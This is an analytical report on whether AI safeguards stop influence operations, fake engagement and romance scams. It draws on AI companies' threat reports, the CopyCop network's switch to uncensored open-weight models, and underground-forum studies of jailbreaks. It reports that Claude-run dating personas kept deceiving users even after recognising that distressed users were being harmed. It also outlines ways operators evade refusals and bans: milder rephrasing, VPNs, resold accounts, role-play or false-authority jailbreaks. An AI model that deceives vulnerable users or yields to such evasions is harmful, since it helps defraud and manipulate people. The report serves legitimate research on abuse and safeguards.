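Anthropic credits outside tips for two of these discoveries. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, led the company to the operator in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat abuse in Kenya. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations.

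Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic saw hardly any response from real readers to most of the articles it identified. Anthropic believes it stopped the agency before an audience could form, though it has an obvious interest in that explanation. State media had the widest genuine reach, but they already had listeners and viewers, so as with Fish Food, the model had little to do with the size of the audience.

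A fake engagement business can succeed without genuine readers. The Istanbul company sold access to a platform whose control panel let customers set the number of artificial views for each target. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. A client who orders a million views may not care who or what produces them. The Istanbul company's software recorded millions of likes and views for another official, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures.

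The case from Bangladesh is more surprising, because fabricated political news seems like something a safeguarded model might refuse to write. The operator wrote a program that asked Claude for invented news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images. The intended audience was rural supporters of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator obtained at least 300 false stories, and Anthropic reports no refusals. It doesn't say how much of the operator's purpose was visible in the requests.

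### Chat partners on dating apps

The largest case by volume in Anthropic's 2026 report was a commercial operation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and assured users that everybody on them was human, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid for each message and video call. These people made the apps more convincing because they could appear on live video and follow users back on social media. Another company's model suggested replies for them to send.

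Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. That is an average of up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. These conversations would score very low on the Breakout Scale because private chats don't spread, but they held real people's attention far better than most of the political comments did, and users paid to keep chatting.

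Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the false advertising or the payments. In a few cases, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the user was being harmed but still answered as the persona. Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the network. It found that the studio got access through resellers in China, and it banned the accounts.

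OpenAI's "Date Bait" case involved a similar mix of people and software. A group probably in Cambodia advertised a fake escort service to Indonesian men, used a chatbot as its flirtatious receptionist, and then moved the conversation to Telegram, where the scammers demanded payments for a series of invented tasks. A few users told ChatGPT that they worked in scam centres, and some requests for tax advice gave "scammer" as the occupation. The scammers' messages suggest that they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. The receptionists' messages became sexually explicit on Telegram, but OpenAI doesn't say who or what wrote the explicit parts.

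These two cases make it less likely that operators who sell intimacy would be the first to leave mainstream models. Many legitimate apps permit flirting and affection. An operator needs a less restricted model only for messages that the mainstream provider doesn't allow, and much of a romance scam is small talk.

### How often a safeguarded model was enough

AkiraBot, Fish Food, the influence service of 2025, Data Center Bandwagon, Anthropic's nine influence cases and the dating network add up to 14 operations. The published accounts mention refusals in three of them and don't describe any operator using an uncensored model. The operators also didn't need the most powerful models. All the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved models below the company's top tier, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

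Nearly all the refused requests that the companies describe were aimed at particular people. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, and Claude refused. Claude also objected to a dossier that defamed a Malaysian politician. The harm was visible in these requests, but it usually isn't in a request for a product comment or a friendly reply.

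In the two Claude cases, the operators continued after a refusal by asking for something milder. This fits a broad definition of a jailbreak, but it required no special technique, and the operators gave up the most aggressive version of what they wanted.

Refusals were also inconsistent. In another case from the same report, Claude refused to create fake personas on a large scale for a China-based operator who was trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Yet the 2025 influence service had obtained more than 100 personas. According to OpenAI, the operators of Tech and Tariffs used ChatGPT to generate comments that harassed Chinese dissidents and repeated antisemitic tropes. A mainstream model will therefore produce some abusive text, at least some of the time.

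Anthropic gives a refusal rate for one operator, an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently on smaller tasks that looked harmless on their own, and fake engagement consists almost entirely of such tasks.

These operators seem to have been more concerned with access and with text that sounded like AI than with refusals. Neither company serves every country and both ban abusers, so operators turned to VPNs, foreign phone numbers, spare accounts and resellers. They also tried to make the text sound less like AI. The Kenyan marketer wanted tweets to look spontaneous, the operator in the Central African Republic told Claude to avoid its usual formatting, and somebody in Trolling Stone removed the long dashes from an article before publishing it. An uncensored model might solve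 the access problem, but it wouldn't necessarily write more naturally.

However, three in 14 can't be read as a refusal rate, because the companies mention refusals when they are interesting, and a case with none reported may have had many. More importantly, an operator who tried ChatGPT, met a refusal and left immediately would probably never become a case. Suppose that 1,000 operators try a mainstream model, and 300 of them leave for an uncensored one in the first hour. A report based on the remaining 700 would make safeguards look almost irrelevant to demand, even though 30% of the operators had switched. OpenAI did catch one user whose campaign apparently went ahead elsewhere after a refusal, because the user came back to have a progress report edited.

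### What the companies can't see

Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it found. It chose its 2025 cases because they illustrated new trends. This selection favours governments, elections and unusual technical methods. People who have ChatGPT write 30 restaurant reviews every morning hardly appear in these reports, although they may well be far more numerous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) did include a case of comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines.

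The reports also don't give the number of accounts each company banned for fake engagement, the number of requests for it, or the share of those requests that the models refused. The closest substitute is a claim in the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* that ChatGPT "flags more scams than it fuels". Even if true, this doesn't show how common the scams are or how often OpenAI catches them.

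Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see somebody plan a campaign and write the posts in Claude, but it relies on public posts, other companies' data and outside researchers to learn what happened next. OpenAI searches for copies of text that ChatGPT wrote, which will miss anything the operator substantially rewrote. Social media platforms see the accounts and posts but not the prompts. A second report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, found that abusers increasingly used several models, so even the writing may be spread across companies.

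Commercial and political interests affect the reports too. A company shows that it is watching when it describes a banned network, and it reassures readers about the harm if it finds that the posts had almost no audience. OpenAI also had a direct stake in Data Center Bandwagon, because the campaign criticised the data centres that OpenAI depends on. OpenAI presents the case as an attack on "democratic AI", though it acknowledges that concerns about electricity prices are legitimate and that the campaign doesn't seem to have shifted public opinion.

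These interests don't make the specific findings unreliable. Many are awkward for the companies, such as Claude continuing to flirt with people in distress, or a spam program using two OpenAI keys for months. The copied tweets and the program's logs are also better evidence than an outsider's guess about which model wrote a comment.

The most serious gap is operators who never use ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who runs an uncensored model at home sends nothing to either company, so they can't appear in its records unless another activity exposes them. The test purchases by NATO StratCom COE avoid this bias because they find fake accounts regardless of the software those accounts use, but they don't show which model wrote a purchased comment.

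## Operations that turned to other models after a refusal or a ban

Outsiders can study an operator's move from ChatGPT or Claude to another model only if the operator leaves evidence elsewhere. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, left plenty of evidence, while a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement left less, by returning to ChatGPT after a refusal. Both operations were political and had state support, so they are an imperfect guide to people who sell likes.

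### CopyCop gets its own model

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, runs websites that look like local newspapers and fills them with rewritten news and invented scandals. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future described CopyCop's early phase in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), counting 12 sites, which had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. The operators copied stories from outlets such as Fox News and Al Jazeera, had a language model translate and slant them, and published roughly one an hour on each site.

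Recorded Future judged that the model was very likely one of OpenAI's. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to rewrite French news from a conservative position against President Macron's policies.

By 2025 the network was very likely running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Much of the evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, who very likely operates the sites. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In June he told French media that he didn't rely on commercial AI services, and footage from the interview shows a program that calls Ollama, software for running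 models on one's own machine. Recorded Future also found a login page for a self-hosted chatbot on a web domain connected to him.

The evidence for the exact model is much weaker. One article from February 2025 contained a stray line of model output that gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. Recorded Future judged a Llama model with a March 2023 cutoff to be the closest match and named its two most popular uncensored versions as candidates. One is a version of Dolphin, which also generated text for the 686 political accounts on X. But models often misstate their own cutoff, and popularity is weak evidence of which version a particular operator installed.

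Refusals may not have driven Dougan away from OpenAI. The leftover instructions suggest that the commercial model had been writing what the operators wanted. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation behind the operation, built the server for another reason, to avoid foreign web hosts that would block its work. The publicity in May 2024 may have mattered too, because OpenAI learned from it what to look for.

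Dougan complained about bias. He wanted models trained "from the Russian perspective" and asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train them on. An uncensored model doesn't solve that problem, because removing a model's refusals leaves most of the outlook it learned from its original training data.

### More sites, the same mistakes

The network kept growing. The Record reported 120 new websites in May 2024, with more than 1,000 invented author profiles. In 2025, Recorded Future found at least 200 more by September, most of them French, as well as 94 aimed at Germany's federal election. The newer sites also published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the network produced fake stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier.

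Counting sites overstates the network's activity, though, because an automated newspaper is easy to add. Of 35 American sites that Recorded Future identified in April 2025, only six had published the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media by September, while the other 29 only recycled news.

The new model also left traces in the text. One article included an explanation that the model couldn't visit websites, and another included a request for the operator to clarify a confusing source text. A supposed exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukraine ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". Recorded Future suspects the uncensored models partly caused these errors, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. The operators seemed to have trouble getting the articles in JSON, a format that publishing software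 can read.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. CopyCop's articles already included its instructions and AI disclaimers when it used OpenAI's models, so nobody was checking them then either. The suspected Llama models also have only 8 billion parameters, and small models tend to follow instructions less reliably whether or not anyone has removed their refusals. Without an error rate for each period, we can't tell whether the switch made the text worse.

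The choice of model may not have mattered much to how far CopyCop's stories spread. Recorded Future says they routinely reach Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale, higher than most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic caught. But the stories that spread usually rely on faked videos, forged documents or invented witnesses, and on friendly influencers who pass them on. In April 2024, a single post of a false story that President Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles got more than 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future counts that story among the articles written by people. Recorded Future (2024) found in June that the AI-generated articles on CopyCop's new sites had spread little on social media.

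The AI-written articles mainly make a site look like a working newspaper until the operators need it for a planted story. Hardly anyone reads these articles, so a small model that makes mistakes is good enough to write them.

### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In the Chinese case in OpenAI's February 2026 report, ChatGPT refused a request in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister soon afterwards. The user wanted to spread hostile comments about her, attack her position on immigration and accuse her of far-right leanings. The plan also involved exploiting anger about the cost of living and American tariffs, spreading praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia, and complaining to Japanese politicians, in some cases from fake email accounts posing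 as foreign residents.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report included everything in the plan except the material on Inner Mongolia, along with a claim that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. The user regularly had ChatGPT edit such reports, so it apparently edited this one too.

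OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The posts had almost no audience. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

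The status reports also described what the user called "cyber special operations", a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300. Their tactics included posing as American immigration officials to warn one dissident and spreading a fake obituary of another. They relied heavily on open-weight models run on their own machines. According to one report, teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

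OpenAI also has no direct evidence that any of these models took over the work that ChatGPT had refused. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models. But the user already had a detailed plan, and 300 people could have finished it without a language model. If they did use DeepSeek or Qwen, they may not have needed an uncensored version. A model's refusals depend on its developer, and a Chinese developer may well set different limits from OpenAI's.

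### From one mainstream model to another

Some operators use several models to divide up the work. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the Russian operation "Stop News", which returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. People running Chinese-language accounts involved in phishing asked ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek. A user in OpenAI's February report asked for image prompts for Google's Gemini. None of these examples shows a refusal that sent the operator elsewhere.

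An operation called "A2Z" is a closer example of displacement. OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 and later linked the actor behind it to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, apparently the service that ran more than 100 fake accounts with Claude. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT or may have used both all along. Either way, it chose a second mainstream model for work that an uncensored one could presumably have done.

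The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reported in August that Russian users were still relying on VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Free uncensored models had been available for years by then. The users may have preferred ChatGPT because it was better or just because it was familiar, but they evidently didn't consider a free model an equal substitute.

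### Futile or costly?

One reading of these cases is that refusals and bans are futile, because a determined operator will find an open-weight model that complies with the request. The Takaichi campaign started within about two weeks of the refusal, and CopyCop produced more after switching models than before. On this view, a strict model mainly inconveniences honest users.

The other reading is that moving costs an operator money, quality and time, which may be enough to deter some people and slow down others. CopyCop's costs are partly known. Suppose that rewriting an article takes 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At the GPT-6 Luna prices used earlier, all 19,000 articles from the early phase would cost

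28.5 × $0.10 + 19 × $0.50 = $2.85 + $9.50 = $12.35

According to the U.S. Treasury, Russian military intelligence (the GRU) helped pay for a server and the rent on the flat that housed it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) notes that Dougan has consistently denied government ties. But *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that files taken from Dougan's computers confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed his activity.

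Most operators wouldn't need a sponsor, because a model with 8 billion parameters runs on a good gaming computer, a small expense for anyone who already owns a phone farm. Skill and time are probably larger obstacles. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that Dougan had worked as an IT consultant and had written his own program for mass-producing articles with AI. A marketer who types requests into a chat window would have more to learn, or would have to pay someone to run the model.

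CopyCop therefore mostly supports the view that safeguards are futile against a well-funded, technically skilled operator who needs large amounts of mediocre text. Its move had drawbacks, but they didn't stop it from growing. The case is weaker evidence about refusals in particular, because fear of being blocked and dissatisfaction with Western models may explain the move just as well.

The Takaichi case also shows that a refusal didn't stop a campaign. It is harder to judge whether the refusal made the campaign less effective. The original hashtag was slightly unnatural Japanese, and accounts later switched to a more idiomatic version. ChatGPT might have caught the problem, but so would a fluent speaker. The tiny audience doesn't prove that the refusal worked, because the unit's other posts did badly too. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which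 fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

### What the company stops seeing

When an operation switches to another model, the AI company also loses information about it. After CopyCop's move, investigators had only a login page, interview footage and the model's leftover remarks to work from. They couldn't examine the operation from the inside until November 2026, when hackers published Dougan's files. Even then, the anonymous source who showed Bernhard the material said it was incomplete.

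The company loses less information by refusing a request than by banning the user, provided the user still wants something else from the model. The Chinese user kept asking for editing help, and from those requests OpenAI learned about hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. If OpenAI had banned the account at the first refusal, it would probably never have learned that the Takaichi campaign went ahead.

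This supports investigating before a ban, but not tolerating abuse indefinitely, because the operator keeps getting help from the model while the company investigates. The information is useful only if the company looks at it, which OpenAI apparently didn't do soon enough with AkiraBot.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of an operation's work before and after it moved from a hosted model to an uncensored one. *Generative propaganda* made a similar comparison for a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after the site adopted AI tools. The site produced more disinformation with the tools, and a survey experiment found that its articles remained as persuasive as before. If an operation's output, error rates and persuasiveness stayed the same after it switched to an uncensored model, it would be hard to argue that switching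 had hindered it. Dougan's leaked files may make this comparison possible for CopyCop if they show when he changed models and why.

AI companies could use their own records to better test whether refusals stop campaigns. Models refuse inconsistently, so some operators get help with a request that others are denied. A company could follow both groups and check how many of the planned campaigns appeared online, how soon and at what size. If the refused campaigns appeared just as often and as quickly, refusals would be nearly futile. If many never appeared, the CopyCop and Takaichi cases would look like exceptions that became known because their operators persisted. The company would have to include commercial spammers, since a seller of cheap comments may give up much sooner than a government-backed operation.

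## What underground forums say about jailbreaks and unrestricted models

AI companies can't study people who gave up on their models early or never tried them, but some of these people write on underground forums, where members ask for jailbreaks, advertise accounts and complain when a model refuses. The largest study of such posts, the one by Hughes and colleagues mentioned earlier, deals with cybercrime in general. But the forums it covers include boards on search spam, social media bots and romance scams, so it is more relevant to the trade in fake engagement than most research on hacking.

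### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

Hughes and colleagues used a small part of CrimeBB, an archive of posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from underground forums and chat channels. The whole archive holds over 100 million posts spanning more than 15 years. In the Euronews article *Cybercriminals gave AI a go — and came away disappointed, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) mistakenly gave that total as the number of posts the researchers had analysed.

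The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept a whole thread if any post in it matched. They then dropped threads started before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Some have nothing to do with AI, since "model" and "prompt" are common words.

Topic-modeling software, which groups similar texts, sorted the threads into 122 topics. Eleven were about AI, including one about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. The AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month. But when the researchers checked the software against six boards devoted to AI, it had failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic, so the counts are better evidence of trends than of totals.

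Most of the findings come from two researchers reading forum discussions. They read 3,203 threads, of which 300 were chosen at random, 300 were spread across the topics and 2,603 were selected by a language model. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. A language model had picked 548 of these, although the researchers had already found that threads chosen this way gave "a wholly misleading characterisation" of the forums when taken alone. The model tended to pick long discussions of coding and missed other uses that were much more common. The 2026 findings therefore probably overstate the importance of coding relative to spam and fake accounts.

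### What the 97.3% figure means

In the first round of the same method, the language model put 95,292 of the 97,895 threads (97.3%) into a category called "other". This figure does not show that nearly everyone on the forums ignores AI or fails to get anything out of it.

But the researchers had asked the model to look for "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to a language model, and for hacking done the same way. So the model could correctly put a thread about mass-produced spam or a new jailbreak in "other".

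The remaining labels were for threads about using vibe coding, the phenomenon in general, a change in how somebody worked, or an obstacle somebody had overcome. The researchers read the threads the model had given these labels and found that roughly 80% were relevant, but the specific label was almost always wrong. They used the labels only to choose what to read, and they don't report how many relevant threads remained in "other". The 97.3% therefore can't be used to estimate how many forum members use AI or how well it works for them.

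### What forum members want from a model

The most common practical aim was to produce more items that each earn very little. People who fill websites with articles for advertising money had been complaining since 2024 that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Many responded by using language models to publish even more. Others sold AI-written ebooks. Such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work, because members had to edit the text to keep search engines from ranking it lower.

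Social media bots were one of the few real successes. According to the University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, AI worked best for hiding the patterns that defenders look for and for running bots used in harassment and fraud. Some members were also trying to get chatbots to recommend their brands by planting mentions on sites that chatbots draw on, such as Reddit. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources ChatGPT used for questions on a niche subject, but hadn't gained any visitors from it. If this starts to work, people will also buy fake accounts to influence chatbots rather than other people.

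Romance scammers used models to talk to more people at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. Some thought customers had become so used to chatbots that a real person could now charge more.

Apart from sexual messages, little of this calls for a model without safeguards. Curiosity explains more of the interest in such models. Threads about crime-branded chatbots were largely requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and excited posts by people who had got a chatbot to talk about something illegal, usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues compare this to beginners installing hacking software mainly to feel part of the scene. Jailbreaking can also bring status. Some members describe it as a form of social engineering (manipulating people), which hackers have long regarded as a skill.

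Members also use chatbots to fake engagement on the forums themselves, writing posts to build up their reputations. This annoys others who come to talk to humans.

Another group wanted mainstream models for less money. Members complained of reaching their usage limits quickly and looked for cheap premium accounts. There was a lively trade in resold accounts, and people asked for help with evading bans, as they had long done for social media. A month of short comments for 1,000 accounts costs only $2.40, but a coding assistant reads and writes far more text, so its users have a much better reason to look for a discount.

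Some of the demand for open-weight models is also a demand for privacy. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) draws on 163 threads from 21 forums, all from January to July 2025. Paquette works for Flare, which supplied the data and sells monitoring of such forums. Experienced members believed that OpenAI and Anthropic helped the police, and one advised others to imagine an investigator's office whenever they opened a new chat. Running an open-weight model at home solves this problem, even if the model refuses as often as ChatGPT.

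In the threads, an account farmer also advertised for a developer to build a tool that would register hundreds or thousands of Twitter accounts a day, using AI to solve the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups. A chatbot that never refuses would be of little use for this.

### From WormGPT to Claude

In 2023 much of the excitement was about chatbots sold specifically for crime. Developers kept advertising new ones on most of the major forums until late 2024, and security companies and journalists covered them widely. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anybody had used one successfully to learn to hack or to produce working tools. WormGPT always appeared in fewer than 25 threads at a time, in a sample that averages about 2,600 threads a month. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

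Forum members talked less about these products from early 2024, and discussion of jailbreaks for mainstream models largely took their place. These jailbreaks typically involve role play, false claims of authority or a gradual change of subject. Members had some early success, but frustration was widespread after late 2024, when they reported that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many regarded the Chinese model DeepSeek as an exception, with lighter safeguards than its American rivals.

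Forum members then began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a method that works today will still work next year. But these models are slower and less capable, and running them takes a lot of computing power.

The threads that Dupont and colleagues read come from the middle of this period. Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the themes they recorded, compared with 8.8% for getting the best results out of commercial models and 2.8% for obtaining subscriptions without paying full price. Forum members considered Claude especially resistant to jailbreaking, though the researchers stress that they report only the models' reputations. They left out discussions of AI pornography and of intimate images made without consent. Mainstream models generally refuse such requests, so the true share of people looking for a way around refusals may be higher.

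From January 2026, forum members followed the software industry in adopting Claude for coding in large numbers. They used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, which rarely requires a jailbreak. People still discussed jailbreaks, but the methods had become more elaborate. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and others announced finished products but then couldn't make money from them. More scammers also sold access to Claude that they didn't have.

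Phone farms became a much more common subject at the same time, along with residential proxies, which make a bot's traffic appear to come from a home. Hughes and colleagues think the spread of AI contributed to this. The evidence for the increase is fairly convincing, because a sample chosen for its discussions of coding is more likely to understate interest in phone farms than to exaggerate it. The increase also fits the costs of running fake accounts, because operators still need devices and connections when text is almost free.

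*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, reports a somewhat different trend, in which people are moving from jailbroken mainstream models to uncensored ones such as Dolphin, which they find more predictable. One Russian-speaking user complained that GPT models became more censored with every update. ReliaQuest quotes selected posts and gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how many people have switched. The two accounts may describe different work. Claude can write a script to manage customer records, but someone who wants help breaking into a company may well have to use another model.

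### Which models fraudsters mention

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) offers a separate check on how much attention crime-branded chatbots get. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on a single forum, Dread, which resembles Reddit but is accessible only through the anonymity network Tor. The communities cover hacking, stolen cards, forged documents, money laundering and other parts of the fraud business. The researchers searched everything from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions.

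| Type of expression | Matches |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT and Claude | 968 |
| Fake images, video and voices | 242 |
| Crime-branded chatbots, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT | 109 |
| Prompting, jailbreaks and related terms | 77 |
| AI companies | 62 |

General-purpose models had about nine times as many matches as crime-branded ones. But the first row includes generic terms such as "LLM", which could mean any language model, including an uncensored one. Without the 219 matches for "LLM", the ratio is still about seven to one.

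People on Dread hardly talked about AI. Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total, matched any of the expressions searched for. The hacking community produced 62% of these matches. The communities on banks and money laundering, where fraudsters discuss carrying out a fraud and cashing out, together produced only eight of the matches. A keyword count can't be used to distinguish satisfied users from people asking whether WormGPT is a scam.

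Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI is of little use at those stages, isn't widely used yet, or is something fraudsters prefer not to discuss in semi-public spaces. None of the nine communities specialises in fake engagement, so the study is better evidence about the reputation of crime-branded chatbots than about what a seller of likes would use.

Dupont and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with 61 threads about legal AI products and 50 about criminal ones. Their method explains at least part of the difference from the Dread study. They searched for discussions of AI's malicious uses, which brings up adverts for malicious AI, whereas the Dread researchers first chose the communities and then counted what came up. Even in Dupont and colleagues' sample, 21 of the 27 criminal products had only one or two mentions, so there was little sign that most of them had a following.

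### Do safeguards slow people down?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that people can get around safeguards, but that the time and cost involved keep novices from producing harmful material on a large scale. The university's press release goes further and credits safeguards with "significant effects in reducing harm", but the study didn't measure those effects.

Most of the evidence for friction is that jailbreaks don't last. But how much this hinders somebody also depends on how long it takes to find a replacement. If a method works for L days and the search for the next one takes S days, the person has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

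L ÷ (L + S)

If a jailbreak lasts five days and finding the next one takes two, a user has a working jailbreak 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, of the time. If the search takes ten days, that falls to 33%. Forum posts give a rough idea of how long jailbreaks last, but they don't show how long the search takes, only that members find it increasingly difficult.

Published jailbreaks are also likely to stop working soonest, because AI companies can read the forums. Someone who finds a good method has a strong reason to keep it private. The lifespan of a few days or a week that forum members report may therefore apply only to widely known methods.

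Low skill could explain many of the same failures. The crime-branded chatbots were advertised as willing to answer anything, and novices still couldn't get useful results from them. Those products ran on weaker models, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The complaints of 2026 are better evidence, because Claude readily writes ordinary code and beginners still couldn't build anything useful with it, even when it didn't refuse. *AI in the underground* (2026), a review of forum posts by Sophos, another security company, also supports this explanation. It describes an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or work with AI specialists, including people who are good at writing prompts.

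However, a jailbreak that takes expertise is much harder for a novice than for an expert, so novices may fail where they would have succeeded without the safeguard.

Saturated markets are another explanation, and perhaps the most important one for fake engagement. Mainstream models have always written blog posts about affiliate marketing on request. People who sell this material are struggling because they have thousands of competitors and get fewer visitors from Google. In romance scams, forum members complained of competition from AI companions and agencies that manage OnlyFans performers. A model without safeguards would only let them produce more of what already sells badly.

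The hardest explanation to test is that successful users don't post. In *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) studied a leaked database of public posts and private messages from the forum Nulled, covering January 2015 to May 2016. They used a language model to classify the first post of each thread as benign, ambiguous or criminal, and its labels matched those of human judges 83% of the time. Of the people who started threads, 37.5% openly posted about crime at least once, and the rest kept to benign or ambiguous subjects. Ambiguous posts were the type most strongly associated with sending private messages, which suggests that some people were deliberately vague in public and explained themselves in private.

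The data are a decade old and don't cover language models, but they make it plausible that public threads miss much of what members are doing. Sophos also warns about people who experiment quietly or withhold what they know, as do Dupont and colleagues.

Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would be selling the results. Forum members normally turn working techniques into tools, tutorials and paid services, and the researchers found hardly any. This argument is good for hacking tools but weaker for jailbreaks, because every additional customer makes it more likely that the AI company will notice the method and block it.

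The researchers also interpret a lack of discussion in two different ways. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined, which they take as a sign that the methods worked and members no longer needed advice. They take the lack of discussion about AI in hacking as a sign that little was happening. Both interpretations may be right, and the researchers had read the threads in each case, but the number of threads can't show whether a method is working or going unused.

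Forum members worry about bans, usage limits and the police reading their chats. These would all remain if a model answered every request, so refusals may not be the safeguard that hinders them.

The evidence indicates that safeguards make it inconvenient for unskilled people to get forbidden material from the best mainstream models, though Anthropic's own reports suggest that a determined operator can still get a great deal of help from one. There is much less reason to think that safeguards limit fake engagement, because most of it consists of text that mainstream models will readily write.

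### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of safeguards by tracking what sellers charge to get around them, which doesn't rely on what forum members choose to discuss. In 2023 one seller offered to make fake nude pictures of real people for $1 each, or 90 for $75. Customers would be unlikely to pay for this if any chatbot did it for free. The price has to cover the seller's computing costs and the skill and time needed to get around safeguards, so it should rise if safeguards improve and drop if they fail.

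A natural test of the theory came in early 2026, when X's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people for ordinary users, prompting calls to ban the platform. If the theory is right, the price of such images on underground forums should have dropped. Hughes and colleagues propose this measure but don't report the prices over time that would show whether they fell.

The prices that other researchers have collected show how difficult it would be to interpret such a series.

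| Product advertised | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google account with a $250-a-month AI subscription, 2025 | $80 | Dupont and colleagues |
| Access keys for several companies' models | 80% below the official price | ReliaQuest |
| Account with verified access for security work | $140, later up to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| Copy of WormGPT | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |

Buyers of the first two products get the usual model, with its usual safeguards, for less than the legal price. The discounted price depends mostly on how easily sellers can steal accounts or abuse free offers, so it provides almost no evidence about refusals.

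Offers of accounts with verified access are better evidence of demand for fewer restrictions, because looser limits are a large part of what the buyer is paying for. According to ReliaQuest, the seller raised the price because of "high demand", and another user claimed to have paid $500 for an account. If these accounts exist, buyers are willing to spend far more on a strong model with fewer refusals than on a month of WormGPT. However, ReliaQuest couldn't verify the offers, and if the accounts don't exist, the asking price is poor evidence of what buyers would pay.

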